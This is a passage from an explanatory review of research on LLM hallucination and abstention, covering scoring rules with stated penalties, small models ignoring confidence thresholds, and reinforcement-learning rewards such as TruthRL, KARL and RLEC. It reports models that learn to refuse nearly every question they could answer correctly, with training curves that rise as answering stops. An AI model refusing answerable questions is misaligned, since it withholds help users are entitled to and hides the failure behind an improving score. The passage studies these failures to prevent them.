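The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, even though only 22% of all its replies were wrong. In the original paper, GPT-5 has a rate of 81% in a high reasoning setting. It got 39% of the questions right, so it must have got about 49% wrong.

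The misreading can also make one model's answers look more trustworthy than another's when they aren't. In the original paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, which implies that about 22% of its replies were wrong. Of the answers that the grader marked right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's, so readers should have trusted an answer from either model about equally. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers because it answered far fewer questions.

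A model with modest knowledge can have a low rate. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on the main score. It must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, or its main score would have put it in the top three. Argon is still much more useful than imaginary model C, but the rate alone can't show this.

Comparisons between models are also slightly uneven, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and a knowledgeable model probably fails on harder questions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that current models found difficult, so neither the rate nor the share of wrong answers estimates how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use.

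### Stating the penalty in the question

An open rubric tells the model how the test scores right answers, wrong answers and blanks. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. For a penalty of 3, a line after the question told the model to abstain if it had less than a 75% chance of being right, and stated that abstaining would earn 75% credit, so the models did not need to work out the threshold from the penalty.

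The experiment tested whether scores would reward a developer for adding a simple method of reducing errors:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

The table shows the average score per question. An arrow leads from the score without this consistency check to the score with it. For penalties of 3 and 9, the table gives only the scores without the check, as Moon quotes them from the paper's supplementary data.

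| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 3 | Stated, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

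The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The first column minus the second is the share of wrong answers, which fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

With a stated rule, the check raised the score at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to reduce hallucination. But at zero penalty the instructions forbade abstaining, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This would probably raise accuracy without a stated rule as well. The original check turns some right answers into blanks, so it would almost certainly have lowered accuracy at zero penalty too.

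The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 favoured the check even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. So the check is worthwhile because of the penalty, not the open rubric. The advantage of stating the rule is that one system can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions blank when no rule was stated, and telling it never to abstain raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 improved the scores of all four models, by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 for Grok 4.

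At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models answered too often. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but each would have scored better by leaving every question blank. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 at a penalty of 9 means it gave wrong answers to at least 17% of the questions, even though it was told to answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right. The check improved scores at these penalties too.

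Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models but scored lowest at a penalty of 9, while Opus 4.5 was the least accurate and scored highest at that penalty. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating the experiment as a controlled comparison between models, since they used default settings and did not adjust for cost. All four models now have successors. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which systems the scores would favour, but not whether developers who used open rubrics would produce more honest models.

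### Do smaller models follow the rule?

The four leading models at least moved in the right direction. In November 2026, Moon used the same wording to test whether smaller open models would too. His main tests covered 12 versions of four such models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of post-training. The questions asked for short facts, such as those in TriviaQA.

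Nobody can observe a model's own estimate of its chance of being right, so Moon looked for behaviour inconsistent with following the rule. If its estimates stay the same, a model that follows the rule should never answer more questions when the threshold rises, or answer a question at a threshold of 90% that it declined at 50%.

The table shows the average share of questions on which the 12 versions abstained. In the second row, the prompt also included Moon's line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

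| | No scoring rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The threshold had almost no effect, unlike the added line. Without the line, abstention even fell by 5.5 percentage points as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. Between 1.4% and 40.1% of the questions, depending on the version, received inconsistent decisions, such as a blank at one threshold and an answer at a stricter one. Moon acknowledges that some of these inconsistencies may be noise, or that mentioning a threshold might itself change a model's estimate.

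With the added line, abstention was already so high at the 50% threshold that it could hardly rise. A model that considered nearly all of its answers less than 50% likely to be right would be correct to decline them at every threshold. For the final version of OLMo 3, this would mean such low confidence in 483 of 500 answers, which is too pessimistic but consistent with following the instruction. Four other models had abstention rates between 38% and 66%, which left more room for an increase, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

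Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, abstention averaged 24% when Moon described the rule as a penalty in points, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, without giving a threshold, produced 55% abstention. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with the penalty and reward wordings in a small test on their models, so small models may be more sensitive to wording.

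A model could fail to follow the rule because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Moon separated these two causes by giving the model the chance. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a statement that this answer was, say, 70% likely to be correct, and the scoring rule. The model then either gave the answer or abstained. At 70%, it should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

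Moon scored how models responded to the threshold, with 1 for following the rule perfectly and 0 for ignoring the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, Qwen3-14B with 0.46 and Phi-4 with 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, even they barely changed how often they abstained. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own confidence about as much weight as the stated chance, so for these two the test doesn't entirely isolate a failure to apply the threshold.

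Moon's results fit earlier studies he cites. Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, although large models abstained more as the threshold rose. Zong and colleagues found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, even though the two can be mathematically equivalent.

A penalised score should also be reported with the number of correct answers. Moon ran the final version of OLMo 3 on 200 questions from a corrected edition of SimpleQA. At a penalty of 3, it answered 24 questions, all wrongly, and scored −0.36. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 scored −0.31 at the same penalty. The question sets and graders differ, but the near tie is misleading because GPT-5 can answer about half of SimpleQA correctly, while OLMo 3 answered only 6% of Moon's questions correctly when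 given no rule.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a threshold, a separate program can apply one. Moon had each model answer without abstaining, then asked it whether its answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to "True". These probabilities were unreliable, so he used questions with known answers to adjust them until they roughly matched how often the model was right. The program released an answer only when the adjusted probability exceeded the threshold.

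This guarantees that the attempt rate never rises as the threshold increases. It fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The program scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 50%, but the two were not clearly different at 75%. At 90%, both scored almost the same as leaving everything blank.

The adjustment also has to be fitted on questions similar to those it will be used for. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program released too many answers at 75% and scored lower than if it had left every answer blank. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program withheld too many answers but still scored higher at 50% than if it had always abstained. A developer who wanted to use this method for biographies of minor engineers would therefore need many such biographies with verified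 facts.

Moon also tried to teach the final version of OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, the model answered only 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. With examples at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But asking for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions it attempted at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%, which removed nearly all of the trained caution. These results come from one model and one training method, so they don't show that such training is impossible, and a single run with Qwen2.5-7B gave better results.

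### Who should set the penalty?

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks giving no answer below a correct answer but above a wrong one. It gives no numbers, and any positive penalty for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so any of the three imaginary models, A, B or C, could be the best.

A single threshold would not suit every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a capacity limit for a lift does more harm than inventing an acronym, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study. The right threshold for the same fact can also depend on how the answer will be used. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about Brennike's birth date. Answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5. A penalty that low may be reasonable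 for a historian who will check the parish register, but not for someone ordering a headstone.

Test makers still have to choose a penalty, and their choice can change which model leads, as with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. Instead of relying on one penalty, they can test at several stated penalties and publish all the scores. A very high penalty on its own would be a poor guide, because at a penalty of 9 a useless blank page scores higher than all four leading models.

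Kalai and colleagues also want established tests to include stated penalties for wrong answers, because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards. OpenAI likewise argues that a few additional tests can't outweigh the main scoreboards if those keep rewarding lucky guesses. This seems right about incentives, though someone would have to decide how to score a blank in a programming test like SWE-bench.

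Users know their own stakes best but rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so tests with an unstated rule are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model that does well when the rubric states the threshold may still be unable to infer a sensible one from a request about medicine or a pub quiz. To test that ability, someone would have to judge the harm of each error and set the scores accordingly.

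A company that builds a product on a model is often better placed to choose a threshold. The maker of a tool for pharmacists knows that wrong doses are dangerous and could state a high threshold in the model's instructions. Moon's results suggest that the company should also check whether the model's decisions change with the threshold, because the wording alone may make the model abstain often. If they don't change, the company could apply a threshold outside the model, provided it has enough checked answers from its own field.

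Nobody knows in advance how much a wrong answer from a general-purpose assistant will matter. The assistant could instead give the date and say how likely it is to be right, so that the user can decide whether that is likely enough to rely on. Kalai and colleagues' scoring covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but they say it would be desirable to adapt tests to replies such as "I would guess". The stated likelihood would have to be reliable, and a user who ignored it would be no better off than with a bare guess.

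## Rewarding abstention in training on short questions

Moon's small models abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. A developer can instead penalise wrong answers during training. The simplest such reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. But training doesn't reliably produce this behaviour. Some models have learned to abstain on everything, and others have never abstained.

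### How a reward changes a model

Most studies of this reward use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of replies to one question.
2. A grader labels each reply, and the reward rule turns the label into a number, r.
3. A program calculates the advantage of each reply, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation.
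4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is when Otto Brennike was born, and the model gives four replies: "1874", which is right, the invented years "1871" and "1876", and "I don't know". A binary reward gives +1 to the right answer and −1 to everything else. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73, while the abstention and the two invented years have −0.58 each.

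With the three-valued reward, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The right answer now has an advantage of +1.51, each wrong answer has −0.90 and the abstention has +0.30. The table shows how these numbers change with the make-up of the group.

| Four replies | Binary reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | Right +1.00, wrong −1.00, abstention −1.00 | Right +0.90, wrong −1.51, abstention −0.30 |
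| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Right +1.73, wrong −0.58, abstention −0.58 | Right +1.51, wrong −0.90, abstention +0.30 |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | All 0 | Wrong −0.58, abstention +1.73 |
| 4 wrong | All 0 | All 0 |

The three-valued reward discourages abstention when right answers outnumber wrong ones and encourages it otherwise, as a 50% threshold should. It encourages abstention most when the model has no right answer. But a group of four wrong answers provides no training signal under either reward, because all four replies receive the same reward.

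### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MuSiQue, none of which they had used for training. Many HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining several facts. The models answered both from memory and with retrieved documents in the prompt.

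The table gives percentages of all questions before and after training. The abstention figures come from subtracting the other two from 100.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama from memory: CRAG | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 |
| NQ | 43.9 → 43.8 | 49.2 → 30.9 | 6.9 → 25.3 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 18.9 | 12.1 → 47.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 → 8.2 | 64.7 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 75.8 |
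| Llama with documents: CRAG | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
| NQ | 44.9 → 53.7 | 50.7 → 24.9 | 4.4 → 21.4 |
| HotpotQA | 44.6 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 14.9 | 6.4 → 32.8 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 → 15.0 | 73.0 → 15.9 | 14.5 → 69.1 |
| Qwen from memory: average of four | 22.7 → 18.6 | 61.4 → 12.9 | 15.9 → 68.5 |
| Qwen with documents: average of four | 38.6 → 37.6 | 46.5 → 14.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 |

The paper's headline result is for Llama on CRAG with documents, where hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. This is one of the favourable cases, since right answers also rose by 7.8 percentage points. When the models answered from memory, without documents, Llama lost about 1 point of right answers on average and Qwen lost about 4, nearly a fifth of its earlier right answers. Even for Qwen, training removed almost 12 wrong answers for each right answer lost.

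Comparing the models with their untrained versions understates how many right answers rewarding abstention loses, because ordinary training on the same questions would have made them more accurate. With the binary reward, Llama averaged 36.7% right from memory and 52.2% with documents. With the three-valued reward, it averaged 31.0% and 44.4%, about 6 and 8 points lower. Wrong answers were also lower than with the binary reward, falling from 63.3% to 20.5% from memory and from 47.7% to 18.8% with documents.

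TruthRL also improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the factual questions it was trained on. Right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and wrong ones fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. With R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to copy "I don't know" on questions it had failed, the model got only 2.4% of GSM8K problems right and left 91.3% unanswered. Rewards therefore seem to teach a model to abstain more selectively than copying a phrase does.

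In this study, raising the reward for abstaining reduced both right and wrong answers. For Llama on CRAG with documents, a reward of −0.5 gave 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong, while +0.5 gave 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. The default of 0 fell in between. Other researchers who varied this reward got much less orderly results.

### Sudden and total abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions in MedMCQA, which come from medical entrance exams. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, and varied only the reward for choosing "I don't know".

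| Abstention reward | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% when the reward for abstaining increased by 0.25, and it reached 100% at a reward of 0.3. At 100%, the model no longer invents answers, but it is useless because it doesn't answer any questions.

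Jha and colleagues regard Qwen's results as more encouraging, and its abstention did rise more gradually, but the results show no sign that training improved its choice of when to abstain. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the value TruthRL uses, Qwen's share of right answers fell by about 10 points and its share of wrong answers hardly changed. With a reward of 0.3, both shares fell by 17 points, so the difference between them was almost the same as before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

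Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward can also make very little difference. They trained three models with TruthRL's method, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and tested each on three sets of questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the attempt rate varied by less than 5 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, attempted 52%, 51% and 47% of the NQ questions as the reward increased. On PopQA, its attempt rate even rose slightly, from about 19% to 23%.

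The formula for the advantage may explain this. In the group with three wrong answers and one abstention, changing the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 halves both the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation. Dividing one by the other therefore gives the same advantages as before, −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for the abstention. Any abstention reward above −1 creates the same pressure to abstain in such a group. The size of the reward still matters in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which may be why Jha and colleagues' models responded to it.

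In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced how that pressure can build until a model stops answering. They sampled groups of replies from Llama and Qwen and excluded those that provide no training signal about abstention, such as groups where every reply has the same label. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Training on any of these groups encourages abstention, so the model becomes more cautious early on, before it has had much chance to learn better answers.

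Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. As abstentions spread, more groups contain only abstentions, and the replies in such a group all have an advantage of zero. In one run with 64 questions per batch, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches prevented total abstention, but right answers still became less common early in training.

### Why learning stops

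GRPO and similar methods usually penalize the model for drifting from its starting version, which should prevent such a collapse. If the starting version answered nearly everything, the penalty should grow as the model abstains more. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this safeguard can fail exactly when it is needed.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question, and v the corresponding log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For a single question considered separately, training changes v at a rate of

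p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the expected reward for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β sets the strength of the pull back. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the pull. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the reward and the pull both have very little effect on a model that almost never answers.

A network uses the same internal features for many questions, so an adjustment that discourages answering a hard question can also discourage answering an easy one. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's overall tendency to answer, and the model can stop answering easy questions too. If every question had its own separate setting, the model would stop answering only the questions where m is negative.

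A developer would not notice from the training curve that a model had stopped answering. A model that answers badly has a negative average reward, while one that always abstains has an average of zero, so the curve rises as the model abstains more, as it would if its answers were improving.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of questions chosen so that answering them all would lose points. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so training had suppressed answering but left the knowledge intact. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

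A single run with the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more. The median then returned to 1.0, although the average reached only 0.65. Collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps to see whether a model recovers.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem once answers become rare. If a group of eight replies has seven abstentions and one answer, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A developer may set a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, but in such groups training will push it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

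These results don't contradict TruthRL. Its penalty is 1, so the intended threshold is 50% anyway. Che and colleagues also suggest that TruthRL's training questions may not have met the conditions for collapse, especially when the models were given documents. TruthRL's results when the models answered from memory are harder to explain, since both models initially got more CRAG questions wrong than right. Che and colleagues made their models choose between answering and refusing with the first token. They haven't tested refusals phrased freely partway through a reply, which are closer to how an assistant normally declines.

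### Models that never try abstaining

Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces during training. If every reply in every group is an answer, training cannot reinforce abstention, even though abstaining would have scored better.

Jha and colleagues had this problem with Granite on difficult mathematics questions. Before training, the model abstained on 0.03% of them. With eight replies per question, only about one group of replies in 400 would contain an abstention if abstentions were spread evenly. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model still never abstained, though its right answers rose from 46% to 66% and its wrong ones fell from 54% to 34%.

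Raising the penalty for errors doesn't solve this. Terven and colleagues use a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, where τ is the required confidence. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers both rewards by 0.2. If every response in a group is an answer rather than an abstention, the group's mean reward also falls by 0.2. Subtracting the mean then leaves every advantage unchanged, so the higher penalty doesn't affect what the model learns from that group.

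One remedy is to teach the model to say "I don't know" before reinforcement learning begins. Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They point out that it made half as many errors as the original model, while its share of right answers was about 10 percentage points lower. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, adding the first step reduced wrong answers by 8 points and right answers by 31, which is a worse result unless errors are very harmful.

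Choosing the "I don't know" examples more carefully made the results worse. When Jha and colleagues used that answer only for questions the model had got wrong, the final model answered 21.3% of questions correctly and 33.7% incorrectly. They attribute this to the large share of such examples, about 60%, which they say the later training could not correct for.

### Fitting the reward to the model's knowledge

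KARL tries to avoid both failures by changing the reward from group to group. If at least one reply in a group is right, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions score −1, like wrong answers. If no reply is right, an abstention scores +1 and a wrong answer −1. One of the four replies about Brennike is correct ("1874"), so this rule would lower the abstention's advantage from +0.30 to −0.58.

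The training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and half use a binary reward that gives 0 to both errors and abstentions, so that the model improves its answers without much pressure to abstain. In the second, all questions use the new reward, which should turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on NQ and also tested it on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). Each cell gives the percentages right and wrong.

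| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Three-valued reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 38.7, 55.3 | 56.3, 43.7 | 34.9, 11.5 | 42.7, 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6, 27.1 | 76.8, 23.2 | 61.4, 6.3 | 67.9, 8.6 |
| BioASQ | 55.8, 43.9 | 66.0, 34.0 | 39.0, 4.0 | 57.7, 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7, 18.0 | 82.4, 17.6 | 71.9, 10.0 | 80.0, 10.9 |

The three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers on every test, most of all on BioASQ, where it fell by almost 17 points. KARL raised the share slightly on NQ and BioASQ and lowered it slightly on the others, while still removing most of the wrong answers. Results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar. On BioASQ, its share of right answers fell by 18 points with the three-valued reward and hardly at all with KARL.

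The second stage reduces right answers as well as wrong ones in Gao and colleagues' results, although they say it turns errors into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy. After the first stage alone, Llama answered 50.6% of the NQ questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly. The second stage lowered the share of wrong answers by about 15 points and the share of right answers by 8. On NQ, the share of right answers is almost 14 points lower with the full method than with the binary reward.

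Whether KARL beats the three-valued reward also depends on the penalty for errors. On NQ, if each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts 1, Llama scores 26 with KARL and 23 with the three-valued reward. If each wrong answer subtracted 3, Llama would score −7 with KARL and just above 0 with the three-valued reward.

One reason may be that a single lucky guess can classify a question as answerable. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight has a 57% chance of including a right answer, in which case KARL penalises abstention as heavily as invention. The result also depends on the reward used in the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward there, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. The final model answered every question, getting 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong.

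### Training with a stated target

Each of these rewards produces a model with one fixed level of caution. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model that adjusts how often it abstains to meet a target in the prompt, such as 90% accuracy among the questions it answers. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had varied both the target in the prompt and the matching penalty during training, but the model behaved the same whatever the target.

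He and colleagues blame division by the standard deviation. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and the abstention gets +1, whether the error penalty is 1 (for a 50% target) or 9 (for a 90% target). Most groups contain only one or two different rewards, so changing the penalty rarely changes the training signal.

The RLEC method subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then −0.5 and +0.5 at the 50% target, but −4.5 and +4.5 at the 90% target. This preserves the difference between targets, but groups with high targets could have too much influence on training. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)ᵇ, where t is the target, and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change which choice is best at a given target, because all the rewards at that target are multiplied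 by the same positive number.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics and HotpotQA questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and average accuracy among the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points short of the 90% target. Multiplying these averages suggests that the stricter target removed wrong answers to about 16% of all questions and right answers to about 14%. Changing the target had little effect on TruthRL and Explicit Risk Thresholding.

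The method doesn't seem to damage the model's underlying ability. When He and colleagues set the target to 0, so that the model had to answer, it got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary accuracy training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

The targets work much better on some tests than on others. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions that was not in the training data, the smaller model fell short of its targets by only 1.5 points on average. On SimpleQA-Verified, where it could answer about 5% of the questions, the average shortfall was 38 points, almost the same as after ordinary training. The larger model did little better there, at 37 points. Both models abstained more than their ordinary versions and so lost fewer points, but they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

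Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must always answer and report a confidence c, and a program withholds the answer later if c is too low. The reward is

2 × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term encourages accurate confidence, but alone it would also encourage failure. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% would average 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% would get 1. With the bonus for right answers, the averages become 1.39 and 1.

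This reward raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 43% to 69% and its attempt rate from 47% to about 80% on the question mixture that had made the model stop answering. Che and colleagues obtained the confidence from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They have not tested whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

### Choosing answers after training

If a program makes the final decision about whether to answer, a developer could train the model purely for accuracy and add the selection step later. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach with TruthRL at the same attempt rate, so neither benefits simply from answering less. With the number of attempts fixed, one fewer wrong answer means one more right answer.

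Training can reduce errors by improving a model's answers or its choices about which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects 5 of them, and the system then withholds 40 answers, 32 of which would have been wrong. That leaves 13 errors among 60 answers, or about 22%. The 5 corrections reflect better answering, and the 32 errors among the 40 withheld answers reflect better choices about what to withhold.

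TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a method that withheld the original model's answers based on semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement between repeated answers. On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy. TruthRL made fewer errors because its training had also improved its answers, adding about 5 right answers per 100 attempted.

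Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with a binary reward and used a classifier of the models' internal activity to decide which answers to give. Across three models and three sets of questions, the share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same attempt rate. The approach did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage was about 5 points on Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, but on the other two models the methods were practically equal, with TruthRL ahead by 0.3 points. The clearer benefit is that the developer can change the attempt rate by moving a threshold instead of training a new model.

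The classifier needs answers already labelled right or wrong. Terven and colleagues tested what happens when the questions change. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3 14B on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions to judge whether an answer was correct. They compared this selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's own judgement, and with several versions of reinforcement learning. The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged over required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. The reinforcement learning row shows only the best version.

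| Method | TriviaQA: right, wrong | NQ: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45, 34 | 15, 42 |
| Filter using the model's own judgement | 16, 5 | 4, 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Trained selector | 26, 4 | 5, 4 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave about 11 more right answers than the filter without giving more wrong ones, though it still withheld many right answers that the original model would have given. On NQ, it scored below a system that left every question blank. About 57% of its NQ answers were right, which is too few when the required confidence is 65% or 85%.

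The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions for each run, and the differences between their versions changed direction between runs. Their earlier experiments do support penalising errors in some form. Training with a penalty scored higher than training with a binary reward in all six combinations of model and dataset, but it beat leaving every answer blank in only one.

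### Moving to harder questions

The results on transfer appear to conflict because the new questions differ in difficulty. KARL trained on NQ, and its most reliable results elsewhere are on easier sets. Llama got about 89% of the questions it chose to answer right on TriviaQA and 86% on BioASQ, compared with 72% on NQ. It had answered most of the TriviaQA and BioASQ questions correctly even before training.

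Terven and colleagues moved in the opposite direction, from TriviaQA to NQ, and their selector did not score above zero. TruthRL shows the same weakness on MuSiQue, the hardest of its four benchmarks. When Llama had to answer from memory, it learned to abstain on three-quarters of the questions, but only about a third of the answers it still gave were right. RLEC missed its targets most badly on SimpleQA-Verified.

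In each of these harder tests, the model or selector became more cautious, but not cautious enough given how little the model knew. A developer who trained a model on questions about well-known people and then asked it for Brennike's birth date would face the same problem.

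## Rewarding restraint in long answers

On a short question, a model mostly chooses between answering and abstaining. In a biography, it has more ways to handle a date it might get wrong. It can omit the date, give only the decade, add safe sentences around it, or cut the whole biography to a line or two. All four raise precision, the share of claims that are correct, so a developer who rewards precision can't be sure which one the model will learn.

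### FactGRPO's reward, term by term

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a method, now usually called FactGRPO, that tries to reward accuracy without shrinking the answer. Training directly on an automatic factuality score had made answers less detailed or less relevant, so the new reward has three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μw

T is the total number of claims VeriScore counts in the answer, and S is the number it counts as supported. A language-model judge compares the answer with one from the model before training, and w is 1 if the judge rates the new answer better and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. An answer that breaks the required format scores −1.

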